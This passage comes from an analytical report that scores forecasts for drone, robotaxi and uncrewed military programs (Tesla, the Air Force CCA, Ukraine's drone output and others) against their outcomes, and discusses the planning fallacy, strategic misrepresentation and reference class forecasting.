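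Unlike nearly all the military and company forecasts in earlier sections, this one comes with a probability. But Musk was wrong in February 2019 when he said he was certain that Tesla would have all the features of full self-driving that year, and that this was "not a question mark". The eight missed years suggest a chance closer to 10 percent than to 99, even after adjusting upward for the cars now driving without employees.

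The forecast will be hard to score because Musk said the software would "work" and that its availability would depend on regulators. Tesla could therefore claim success with a few demonstrations abroad. Ehsan reports that nine European Union countries had approved Full Self-Driving by the third quarter of 2026, but only with a driver supervising. A fair test is whether customers in many countries can regularly ride in unsupervised Teslas outside small mapped zones by the end of 2027.

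## Programs that kept their dates

Tesla's self-driving forecasts failed year after year, and most of the military programs in earlier sections missed their main dates. Such forecasts may usually be too early, or late programs may be easier to find because auditors and reporters write most about programs in trouble.

GAO's 2026 assessment covered 32 major weapon programs that were not chosen for being late, most of them between the start of development and early production. Over the previous year, two had officially delayed initial operational capability (IOC) by about a year or more, and eight others had delayed events that lead up to it, such as operational tests or production decisions. If every program had the same ten-in-32 chance of a delay each year, only about one in ten would go six years without one. The real share is probably higher, because the same troubled programs tend to slip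 repeatedly.

Delay is therefore common even among programs that weren't chosen for being late. But GAO's figures don't show that schedule ratios above 2, like Orca's, are typical. The cases in earlier sections probably overstate the usual delay.

The US Air Force's drone wingmen and Ukraine's wartime drone production are two of the best candidates for programs that met their targets.

### The Air Force's drone wingmen

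A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside crewed fighters, carrying extra missiles or sensors. It mostly flies itself, with brief directions from a fighter pilot. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a young defense company, and General Atomics, which makes the Predator drones, to build and test prototypes. Officials forecast a production decision in fiscal 2026 and "a fully operational capability before the end of the decade", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*.

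The public forecast of first flights came later, in May 2025, when the Air Force expected both prototypes to fly that summer, according to Defense One's *Air Force begins ground testing for CCA program* (2025). That month it also gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a more cautious date, the end of the calendar year (*Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*). The table scores the summer forecast, counting from mid-May to the end of summer on September 22. The actual flight dates come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

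| Forecast made | Event | Due | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Production decision | September 2026 | June 17, 2026 | 0.9 |
| May 2025 | General Atomics' first flight | Summer 2025 | August 27, 2025 | 0.8 |
| May 2025 | Anduril's first flight | Summer 2025 | October 31, 2025 | 1.3 |
| September 2025 | Anduril's first flight | Mid-October 2025 | October 31, 2025 | About 1.7 |

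Both aircraft met the safer date. The production decision is the most impressive result, because the Air Force forecast it 29 months ahead. The flight forecasts came only a few months ahead, after the companies had built the aircraft.

Anduril was late partly because it attempted a harder flight. It wanted its aircraft to take off and land at the push of a button, and the software took longer than expected, according to Defense One's *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for ‘semi-autonomous’ first flight* (2025). General Atomics used a human operator at a ground station for its early flights and left semi-autonomous flight for later, so its aircraft met the forecast without showing the ability that sets a CCA apart from older drones.

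An early first flight is weak evidence that the rest of a program will move quickly. Boeing's MQ-25 demonstrator flew 13 months after the Navy awarded its contract, while the two CCAs took 16 and 18 months. But the Air Force awarded CCA production contracts after 26 months, and the MQ-25 received production approval after 93.

### Production and price

The Air Force gave production contracts to both companies in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, officials said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The contracts cover three batches of undisclosed size. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force expected to award production itself in fiscal 2027, once Congress had passed a budget. The Air Force therefore met its forecast for the decision, but had yet to make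 the main purchases. It had $891 million for the CCA in fiscal 2026 and asked for $1.431 billion for 2027, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026).

The Air Force aimed to pay about a third of the price of an F-35 fighter for each CCA. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter programs, says it is meeting or beating that goal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts that at roughly $30 million or less. The price is classified, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost ratio. GAO's assessment has no separate entry for the CCA and leaves out classified programs. Nearly all the public evidence of the program's success therefore comes from the Air Force and the two makers.

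The program's one serious accident came in April 2026, when a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff because of an autopilot programming error. The company stopped test flights for about six weeks. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the choice of companies.

Anduril's Ohio factory produced its first aircraft in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In September, the Air Force received a new General Atomics aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). By December 1, a General Atomics Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The aircraft were still in testing, and the Air Force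 had not announced initial operational capability.

### The harder dates still ahead

In March 2024 Air Force leaders hoped to reach IOC in as little as five years, or by about March 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous, Armed and Dangerous* (2024). The Air Force has since declined to say how many aircraft IOC requires or when it plans to declare it, so it could later choose a number that lets it meet the 2029 date.

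The promise for the end of the decade has become vaguer too. In April 2024 the Air Force said it would field a "fully operational" capability. In October 2025 it promised "substantial operational capability", and in June 2026 the Air Force secretary spoke of plans to "procure over 150 combat capable CCA". The changes may be accidental differences in press release wording, but an order for 150 aircraft would satisfy only the last version. Replicator's promise to field drones similarly became a promise to buy them.

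Meanwhile the planned numbers have grown. By September 2026 the Air Force wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). If it has 150 at the end of 2030 and the new target falls at the end of 2032, manufacturers will have to deliver about 175 a year in 2031 and 2032, more in each year than in the whole period through 2030.

### Ukraine's million drones

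In December 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine would produce a million drones in 2024. Nearly all were to be small first-person-view drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The minister for strategic industries, Oleksandr Kamyshin, also promised more than 10,000 medium-range attack drones and more than 1,000 long-range ones.

Ukraine's defense ministry reported in December 2024 that the armed forces had received more than 1.2 million drones that year, at least 1.2 times the target of one million. Zelensky had said in October that the government had contracts for 1.5 million, and later estimates put total production at around 2 million. These figures count different things, but all exceed one million.

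In March 2025 the defense ministry set a much higher target for the next round, saying it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. Published figures for 2025 range from about 3 million of these drones delivered to about 4 million drones of all kinds built. These figures give a quantity ratio of about 0.7 to 0.9, so Ukraine probably missed its second target while roughly doubling its output.

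No public audit supports these numbers. The government has reason to exaggerate, because high output reassures its allies and worries Russia, and reason to hide details that would help Russia find the factories. Officials also switch between drones built, ordered and delivered, and sometimes quote capacity, which is what factories could build if someone paid them. In October 2024 Zelensky put capacity at 4 million a year, far above that year's orders. Official counts can also miss drones assembled by volunteers and army workshops, so they could be too low as well as too high.

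Battlefield evidence supports the scale but does not confirm the exact numbers. In early 2025 researchers at RUSI, a London defense institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, though such drones still counted toward the million.

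### Causes and easier targets

Both CCA makers started from existing designs. General Atomics drew heavily on the XQ-67A, a drone that had already flown. Anduril bought the small company that had developed its design in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. Anduril's claim that it went from a "clean-sheet design" to flight in 556 days leaves out that earlier work, because the 556 days run from about the date of the Air Force contract.

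An existing design doesn't guarantee that a program stays on schedule. Boeing also started the MQ-25 and Orca from existing designs, but it had to redesign much of Orca to meet the Navy's requirements. Helfrich told reporters that the production CCAs are fundamentally the same aircraft as the prototypes, though the companies have changed them to meet operational needs. If those changes stay small, the CCA should keep more of its head start.

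GAO's wider evidence supports the same conclusion. Of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, and many of those struggled to deliver. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Mature technology is thus the best-supported explanation for why programs keep their dates, but choosing it also means choosing an easier target, because the buyer has to accept roughly what the technology can already do.

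Having several makers also helps a program stay on schedule, provided the buyer can use any of the products. If two companies each have an even, independent chance of flying on time, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will, but only a 25 percent chance that both will. When Anduril was late, the Air Force still had a CCA in the air, and when General Atomics stopped flying after its crash, Anduril could continue. Ukraine spread its orders across hundreds of firms, so no single failure mattered much. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, still considers the program high-risk but agrees that buying both designs reduces that risk.

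Ukraine's army needed drones immediately, but urgency alone can't explain much, since Orca was also meant to fill an urgent need and still ran years late. The army helped more by giving quick feedback. Units told makers when Russian jamming defeated a drone, and the makers could change the next small batch. That kept the drones useful, but it does little to explain how factories built so many, since frequent changes usually slow a production line.

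The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program is a better numerical comparison because it buys the same kind of drone. It had several makers, simple designs and a demanding customer, yet only 45 percent of its first 30,000 drones arrived roughly on time. Ukraine's makers could use the cheap Chinese parts that Drone Dominance suppliers cannot, and they had been expanding for more than a year before Zelensky set the target. Available parts and working factories probably explain more of the difference than urgency does.

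A narrow milestone makes a forecast easier to meet but doesn't speed up delivery. According to GAO, the Navy finished the fast-track phase of one hypersonic missile program early but delivered no capability. General Atomics' summer flight was a narrower milestone than Anduril's. Ukraine's milestone of a million drones was also narrow, but it was close to what the army needed, because the army expected to lose most of its drones.

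The next CCA date is harder to meet with a partial result. Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins are competing to write the software that will fly the aircraft on missions. The Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027, and the winner's software must meet the IOC standard by then. The Air Force bought the aircraft before this software was ready, and unfinished software helped delay both Replicator and Anduril's first flight.

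## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Air Force's drone wingman program met most of its early dates, and Ukraine beat its first target of a million drones. Few other programs did as well. The table compares the main forecasts, with several rows for forecasters who made several kinds of promise. Most targets for an event have a schedule ratio, and most targets for a number have a quantity ratio. A dash means that the ratio doesn't apply or can't be calculated from public figures.

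| Forecaster | Issued | Target | Outcome | Schedule ratio | Cost ratio | Quantity ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | Aug. 2018 | MQ-25 tanker drone: IOC by Aug. 2024 | Expected Feb. 2029 | 1.75 | 1.01 | – | Unfinished |
| US Navy | Mar. 2019 | Ten large robotic ships by Sept. 2024 | None | – | – | 0 | Cancelled |
| US Navy and Boeing | Feb. 2019 | Five Orca submarines by Dec. 2022 | First in Sept. 2025, last expected Jan. 2027 | 2.1 | 1.64 | 0 | Unfinished |
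| Pentagon | Aug. 2023 | Replicator: thousands of drones by Aug. 2025 | Hundreds | – | – | 0.04 to 0.45 | Unclear |
| Pentagon | Mar. 2026 | Drone Dominance: 30,000 drones by early Aug. 2026 | 13,440 by Aug. 25 | At least 1.13 | – | 0.45 | Unfinished |
| US Customs and Border Protection | Plan for fiscal 2013 | 23,296 drone flight hours | 5,102 | – | – | 0.22 | Finished |
| Amazon | Dec. 2013 | Drone deliveries in four to five years | 2022 | 1.6 to 2.3 | – | – | Finished |
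| FAA | 2011 | 25,000 commercial drones in ten years | 488,043 | – | – | 19.5 | Finished |
| FAA | 2016 | 542,500 commercial drones in 2020 | 488,043 | – | – | 0.90 | Finished |
| US Congress | 2024 | Proposed rule on long-distance drone flights by Sept. 2024 | Aug. 2025 | 3.7 | – | – | Finished |
| General Motors | Nov. 2017 | Cruise robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | June 2022 | 2.2 | – | – | Closed in 2024 |
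| Waymo | Mar. 2018 | Driverless public service by end of 2018 | Oct. 2020 | 3.3 | – | – | Finished |
| Jaguar Land Rover and Waymo | Mar. 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars by about 2022 | At most 1,500 | – | – | At most 0.075 | Deliveries over |
| Waymo | By late 2025 | Five more cities in 2026 | All open by spring | – | – | 1.0 | Finished |
| Waymo | Feb. 2026 | 1 million paid rides a week by end of 2026 | Over 500,000 in early Nov. | – | – | At least 0.5 so far | Unfinished |
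| Elon Musk | Apr. 2019 | Over a million robotaxis by end of 2020 | None | – | – | 0 | Unfinished |
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | Basics of driving itself anywhere by end of 2020 | Not in customers' cars by Dec. 2026 | At least 15 | – | – | Unfinished |
| Elon Musk | Jan. 2025 | Unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Jan. 2026 | 2.4 | – | – | Finished |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | 1,500 robotaxis in two areas by end of 2025 | About 160, with employees aboard | – | – | 0.11 | Finished |
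| US Air Force | Apr. 2024 | CCA production decision in fiscal 2026 | June 2026 | 0.9 | – | – | Finished |
| US Air Force | May 2025 | Both CCA prototypes in flight by end of summer 2025 | Oct. 2025 | 1.3 | – | – | Finished |
| Ukraine | Dec. 2023 | A million drones in 2024 | Over 1.2 million | – | – | At least 1.2 | Finished |
| Ukraine | Mar. 2025 | 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025 | About 3 to 4 million | – | – | 0.7 to 0.9 | Finished |

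The schedule ratios for the MQ-25 and Orca will hold only if the Navy meets its latest dates. Orca's cost ratio starts from a 2016 estimate and includes inflation.

### Errors in time, number and cost

Of the 23 forecasts, 18 were too optimistic, three came true, and one, the FAA's 2011 forecast, was far too low. The remaining one, Waymo's forecast of a million weekly rides, doesn't come due until the end of December. Even if we excuse Amazon and Jaguar Land Rover, whose wording was looser than a firm promise, 16 forecasts were too optimistic.

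Eleven forecasts have a schedule ratio, and the median is 2.1, so the middle program took about twice as long as its forecaster expected. Eight of the 11 ratios fall between 1.3 and 3.7. Musk's five-month forecast of July 2020 alone pulls the mean above 3. The median falls only to about 2.0 without Congress's deadline for the drone rule, which was an order and not an estimate. It rises only slightly if the list includes the Navy's large surface vessel, which would have a ratio of at least 5.2 if the Navy still wanted it. These are prominent programs, not a random sample, so the median may not hold for uncrewed programs in general.

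Quantity forecasts were the least accurate. Thirteen have come due, and their median ratio of actual to forecast quantity is between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on how many drones Replicator delivered. In eight of the 13, the actual quantity was less than half the forecast, and in three it was zero.

Some of the shortfall in quantity is the same lateness counted a second time. Orca's contract called for the first submarine after about 22 months and the fifth after 46. If every delivery takes 2.1 times as long as planned, the first submarine arrives around month 47, just after all five were due. The quantity ratio is then zero, even if the Navy eventually gets all five. This is why McNicol could find that the median weapon program bought its full planned quantity while the median here is around a third. Other ratios are low for reasons unrelated to lateness. The Navy dropped the large ship, Waymo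 stopped taking Jaguars, and Customs and Border Protection didn't have the money to fly its drones as planned.

Cost is the hardest measure to score because only the MQ-25 and Orca have a cost ratio, and neither ratio counts Boeing's losses. On this limited evidence, buyers' cost forecasts were the least wrong.

### Fixed-price contracts

Boeing built the MQ-25 and Orca under fixed-price incentive contracts. The Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large drone that watches the ocean from high altitude, had a development contract that GAO's July 2026 assessment lists as cost-sharing. In 2008 the Navy planned for the Triton to reach IOC in December 2015, and it did so in 2023, a schedule ratio of about 2.0. The ratio was 1.75 for the MQ-25 and 2.1 for Orca. The type of contract had no visible effect on the delay, although three programs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

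Fixed prices protected the Navy's budget, but only for work already under contract. The Ship to Shore Connector, a crewed hovercraft that carries troops and vehicles to the beach, also has a fixed-price incentive contract. According to GAO, its total cost still rose by more than $2 billion in about a year, mostly because of labor, materials and overhead, and it has breached the legal limits on unit cost growth twice in five years. The same effect appears on a smaller scale with the Orca, where the Navy planned to pay about twice the prototypes' ceiling price for each of the next vehicles.

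The robotaxi companies had no government contract and spent their owners' money, but their launch forecasts were no better, with ratios of 2.2 to 3.3.

### First launches and later growth

Forecasters did worst on the first launch of something new. Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Amazon all took at least about twice as long as forecast, and the first Orca, counted separately, took 3.6 times as long. Waymo then opened on time all seven cities it had firmly promised for 2025 and 2026.

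After launch, the forecast errors are in volume rather than dates. Waymo's ridership and Tesla's fleet grew much more slowly than forecast, and Customs and Border Protection flew its drones far less than planned.

Weapon programs don't seem to improve in the same way after the first unit. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapon purchases, told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy has for decades blamed trouble with a new ship on its being the first of its class, but that the trouble regularly spreads to the ships that follow (Oakley, 2025, *Navy Shipbuilding*). Orca's forecasts also stayed about as wrong after construction began as before, whereas Waymo's dates became more accurate once its cars had carried the public for years without drivers. This suggests that experience with a product in ordinary use improves forecasts more than time spent on the program does.

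### The Pentagon's record

GAO gives the best measure of how long American weapons programs usually take to reach initial operational capability (IOC). Of the 75 major programs in its 2026 review, 43 had reached IOC, in an average of 132 months from program start. Another 17 had not, and expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 had no date or a secret one, so the true average is probably longer.

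These figures measure how long programs took, not how far they missed their forecasts. But they show where the MQ-25 forecast went wrong. The Navy promised the drone in 72 months and now expects it to take 126, slightly less than the average for programs that reached the same milestone. The drone is being built at a normal pace, and the mistake was to expect it in little more than half the normal time.

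Programs on the Pentagon's fast-track route are supposed to finish within five years, but many started with immature technology. GAO adds that 11 of them started without identifying which technologies were critical. A program can't give a sound date without knowing which parts are difficult. One of the 11, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, identified its critical technologies seven years after it joined the fast track, and several were immature.

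A RAND study of completed programs, summarized by Younossi and colleagues, found that costs also grew, to an average of 46 percent more than estimated when full development began. That cost ratio of 1.46 falls between those of the MQ-25 and Orca. Growth in development costs was no lower in later decades than in earlier ones, despite repeated reforms. But a few programs can account for most of the growth. *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth* (Leonard and Wallace, 2014) traced most of the growth in Air Force programs to the F-35A fighter and three space programs. Those four made up 95 percent of the growth in the programs still under way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs’ Cost Growth*.

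### Flyvbjerg's database and milder records

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected the outcomes of more than 16,000 of them, from dams and highways to computer systems and the Olympic Games, according to his co-author Dan Gardner (Mind Tools, 2023). In a second clip, Gardner said that a little under half of the projects came in on budget, 8.5 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits (Mind Tools, *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023). Three of the 22 forecasts in the table, or 14 percent, came true, and each forecast had to pass only one test.

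The worst projects in the database are much worse than the typical one. About 18 percent of computer projects overran their budgets by more than half, and those overran by 447 percent on average, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Dams differ from drones in how their cost overruns compare with their schedule overruns. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives a mean cost overrun of 96 percent for hydroelectric dams but a mean schedule overrun of only 42 percent. Drones and robotaxis missed their dates by more than 42 percent, while Boeing's losses kept the Navy's costs down.

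Some transport programs have kept closer to their cost forecasts. Dutch transport projects overran by 16.5 percent on average, according to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), and about a third came in up to 20 percent under budget. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, examined all 138 major road schemes that England completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4 percent more than forecast, but the typical scheme in the later half cost 6 percent less than forecast.

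The difference is probably due partly to the kind of work. England's road agency builds roads every year and has records of what earlier ones cost. The worst overrun among the Dutch projects, 164 percent, was on the country's first bored tunnel. A first robotaxi service or robotic submarine is much more like that tunnel than like a routine road project.

### Whether uncrewed programs do worse than crewed ones

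Four American military drones or robotic vessels have a usable schedule ratio: the CCA at 0.9, the MQ-25 at 1.75, the Triton at about 2.0 and Orca at 2.1. The mean is 1.7, with a 95 percent range of about 0.8 to 2.6. These figures are too few and too scattered to show whether uncrewed programs are on time on average or take more than twice as long as forecast. The milestones also differ, since the CCA's is a production decision and Orca's is a delivery.

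Two crewed Navy ship programs also ran late or over budget, so they give no reason to think that leaving out the crew caused the trouble. The Constellation frigate was about three years late on a plan of six or seven years, or about 1.5 times the planned time, before the Navy cut the class from 20 ships to two. The Navy planned 32 Zumwalt destroyers and bought three, which Oakley says cost over seven times the original estimate per ship.

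The causes also look alike. GAO reports that the first estimate for the Ship to Shore Connector assumed a craft much like the Navy's old one, but the new design differed more than expected. Boeing made nearly the same mistake when it expected Orca to resemble Echo Voyager. Construction of both the frigate and the submarine began before their designs were settled.

Older drones fit neither side neatly. The Air Force's Global Hawk, from which the Triton derives, began in the 1990s with a target price of $10 million per aircraft. The aircraft the Air Force later bought were larger and cost several times that. In 2001 it planned to buy 63 but ended up with 45. Yet it was flying Global Hawks over Afghanistan in 2001, while they were still in development, so a program can do badly against its plan and still be useful early. The Triton also entered service, with 11 of the latest version deployed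 by early 2026, but the Navy has delayed its next upgrade by 18 months, to March 2029.

A fair comparison would pair crewed programs with uncrewed ones that began at about the same time with equally mature technology, but nobody has assembled enough such pairs.

### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People who forecast their own work tend to imagine how it will go and give too little weight to how long similar work has taken.

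In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honors theses. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a schedule ratio of 1.6. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, about a week less than they took. The Navy's threshold date for the MQ-25 was also too early, by years.

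The students had little to gain by giving misleading answers, so the experiment shows that sincere people can be this wrong. It also found that people who predicted someone else's finishing time tended to be too pessimistic. Two of the oddest results here fit that pattern. Brooks allowed 14 years for flexible robotaxis, and they took less than seven. In 2011 the FAA forecast what other people would buy, and its forecast was too low by a factor of almost 20. But outsiders can also be too optimistic, as the FAA was in 2016, when its forecast of drone sales was far too high.

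A mental habit can't easily explain why the size of the error changes with the budget. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) compared 156 completed weapon programs by the state of defense funding when officials approved them.

| Period | Average unit cost growth, approved in lean years | Average unit cost growth, approved in rich years |
|---|---|---|
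| Fiscal 1965 to 1986 | 46 percent | 18 percent |
| Fiscal 1987 to 2009 | 37 percent | 2 percent |

Program managers would have to be much more prone to wishful thinking in lean years for the planning fallacy to produce this pattern alone.

### Strategic misrepresentation

McNicol attributes low estimates to competition between programs for money, which is hardest when money is short. A manager can make a program look cheaper by assuming a lighter aircraft, bigger yearly orders than future budgets will allow, or large savings from a new way of working. Senior officials then approve the estimate, sometimes understandably, because otherwise they would have to cancel or delay something else.

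The statistical support is moderate. In McNicol's model, which accounts for a program's priority and the acquisition policy of the time, approval in well-funded years is associated with 22.7 percentage points less cost growth. If funding had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The model explains only a quarter of the variation between programs, and it covers cost, not dates. Scarce money also can't explain the MQ-25's dates, because the Navy set them in 2018, when defense budgets were rising.

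Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached a similar view about transport projects in 2002. Flyvbjerg's later work allows for both causes, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that the balance shifts toward deception as political and organizational pressure rises.

The statistical argument against honest error is that most of the misses are in the same direction. The Muskrat Falls report finds that 77 percent of dams went over budget and 80 percent finished late, and concludes that bad luck would have been spread more evenly. This pattern rules out unbiased error, but the forecasters may still have been sincerely optimistic.

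No case here includes proof that a forecaster knew a date was false. The closest evidence concerns a price, because Boeing seems to have deliberately bid below cost for the MQ-25 drone. In October 2018, less than two months after winning the contract, it took a $691 million charge against its earnings for planned investment in the MQ-25 and in a training jet for the Air Force. Its expected loss on the MQ-25 alone later grew to about $1.16 billion, so it also seems to have underestimated how much it would lose.

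### Flyvbjerg's critics and his replies

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack the method and conclusions of the 2002 paper. They say the choice between error and lie is a false one, because projects change as people learn more about them. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) divides researchers into "evolution theorists", who blame changes in a project's scope, and "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, who blame psychology and deception. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, write that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rests on "methodological artifacts".

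Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that researchers must measure an overrun from the decision to build. Later estimates, such as the one in a signed contract, already include some of the growth. They also complained in 2019 that Love's side had not answered their main criticisms. They are right about the baseline, for the same reason that a weapon program should be scored against its original forecast.

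Chapman's criticism is harder to answer because Chapman counts from the final decision to build, as Flyvbjerg recommends, and still finds small overruns on English roads. The roads data are public, while Flyvbjerg's database isn't open to other researchers. Chapman also prefers the median, which a few very large overruns barely affect. A study of 620 Norwegian road projects found a mean overrun of 7.9 percent and a median of 2.0 percent. The mean is more useful to someone paying for many roads, because the total cost includes the very large overruns, while the median is a better guide to the next ordinary road.

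These objections weaken the claim that nearly all projects overrun badly, but they matter much less for the cases here, because the forecasts and outcomes are public.

### The most optimistic bidder

The forecasts that buyers accept can be too early on average, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased, because buyers choose among several. Suppose five companies each estimate a job that will really take 60 months, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. The shortest of the five estimates will average about 46 months, so a buyer who picks it gets a schedule ratio of about 1.3. With two companies, the shorter estimate averages 53 months, and the ratio is 1.1.

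Orca had two competing designers and a ratio of 2.1, so choosing between them can explain only a small part of the delay unless their estimates were very far apart. Selection also happens earlier, when officials decide which programs to start. Programs that look quick and cheap win approval, and the record contains no outcomes for those that looked slow. In the robotaxi business, investors and reporters do some of the selecting. A chief executive who had said in 2016 that driverless cars were ten years away would have attracted less money and press coverage.

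### Changes in requirements and law

Some delays have nothing to do with the quality of the forecast. *Sources of weapon system cost growth* (Bolten, 2008), a RAND study of 35 mature weapon programs, attributes more than two-thirds of their cost growth to government decisions. The figures are 22 percent for changes in quantity, 13 percent for new requirements and 9 percent for schedule changes, compared with 10 percent for errors in the cost estimate.

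McNicol, by contrast, considers unrealistic baselines the largest source of cost growth. The two disagree partly because McNicol adjusts costs to the original quantity, which removes the largest item on Bolten's list. The rest of the disagreement is about cause and effect. The Navy cut the Zumwalt class from 32 ships to 16, then eight, then three, partly to offset rising costs, so a bad estimate led to cuts that an accountant would record as decisions.

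In most of these programs, the obstacle already existed on the day of the forecast. Orca's demanding requirements were in place before Boeing signed for the first four vehicles, and American law already barred Chinese parts when the Pentagon set its five-month deadline for Drone Dominance. Outside changes had the largest effect on the Navy's large surface vessel, which Congress held back. Regulation explains part of Amazon's delay, but outside changes explain little of the MQ-25's.

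## How past slippage can correct a new forecast

The median program in the previous section's comparison took about twice as long as forecast. Reference class forecasting uses the whole spread of past results, so a reader can find a date for whatever chance of success they need. Doubling the time in every new announcement would give a single date without showing how likely it is.

### How the method works

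The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. Kahneman illustrated it with a team he had joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recounts. The expert had known about the other teams but had not used that knowledge in the first estimate.

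To apply the method to a date, a forecaster takes four steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out the schedule ratio of each one.
3. Put the ratios in order from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a chance of success and read off the ratio that this share of the projects stayed within. Multiply the new forecast by it.

The same steps work for costs. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* found that 52 percent of past hydroelectric dams overran their budgets by 40 percent or less, but that a budget needs an extra 104 percent to have an 80 percent chance of being enough. A government that expects a dam to cost $1 billion would therefore need to budget about $1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget and $2.04 billion for an 80 percent chance.

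### The UK Treasury's percentages

The British government requires its officials to correct for optimism. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives upper and lower percentages to add to a project's estimated duration and capital cost. Officials start with the upper percentage and move toward the lower one as they deal with the risks.

| Project type | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
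| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |

The higher figures, which the guidance calls "upper bounds", are average overruns from past projects, so many projects overran by more. In one example, planners expect to build a specialist hospital in 28 months, and adding 39 percent raises the forecast to about 39 months. If the planners manage some of the risks, for instance by hiring only contractors who have built such hospitals, the forecast falls to about 36 months. The Treasury wants independent checks before anyone reduces a percentage in this way.

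Drones and robotaxis fit best in the equipment and development category, which includes software and "leading edge" projects. Adding 54 percent to a 12-month forecast gives about 18.5 months. An increase of that size would have been too small for at least seven of the 11 schedule ratios in the previous section. The Treasury's figures come from a 2002 review of large British projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, before any company had sold a driverless ride.

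Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), public bodies should measure their own past forecasting errors first and use the generic percentages only if they have no such record. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still uses these percentages. It adds 66 percent to the cost of an invented £100 million engineering project, then subtracts £30 million from that addition when the planners spend £10 million to remove a £30 million risk.

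### Whether such corrections work

The best evidence is about costs. Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that 39 transport projects approved after the change overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent in the 2002 review.

Some of that improvement may come from measuring at different stages. According to its guidance, the Treasury measures its averages from the outline business case, an early approval stage, while Park measures from the approval of construction, when the design is complete. Estimates usually improve between those stages. Park also leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects.

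Park's comparison with the United States, which had not adopted the method, avoids the first problem. American planners set budgets that should have been enough 70 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of their 68 projects stayed within them. British planners aimed for 50 percent, and 62 percent of their projects stayed within budget. However, the two countries may differ in other ways, and the difference in average overruns was weaker when only road projects were compared.

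Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and found that most comparisons favored the method, with exceptions. A long study of one Danish public megaproject found no improvement in the project's cost estimates. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also rejected some good ones. Pessimistic dates have a similar drawback, because someone who always expects delay will be unprepared when a system arrives on time.

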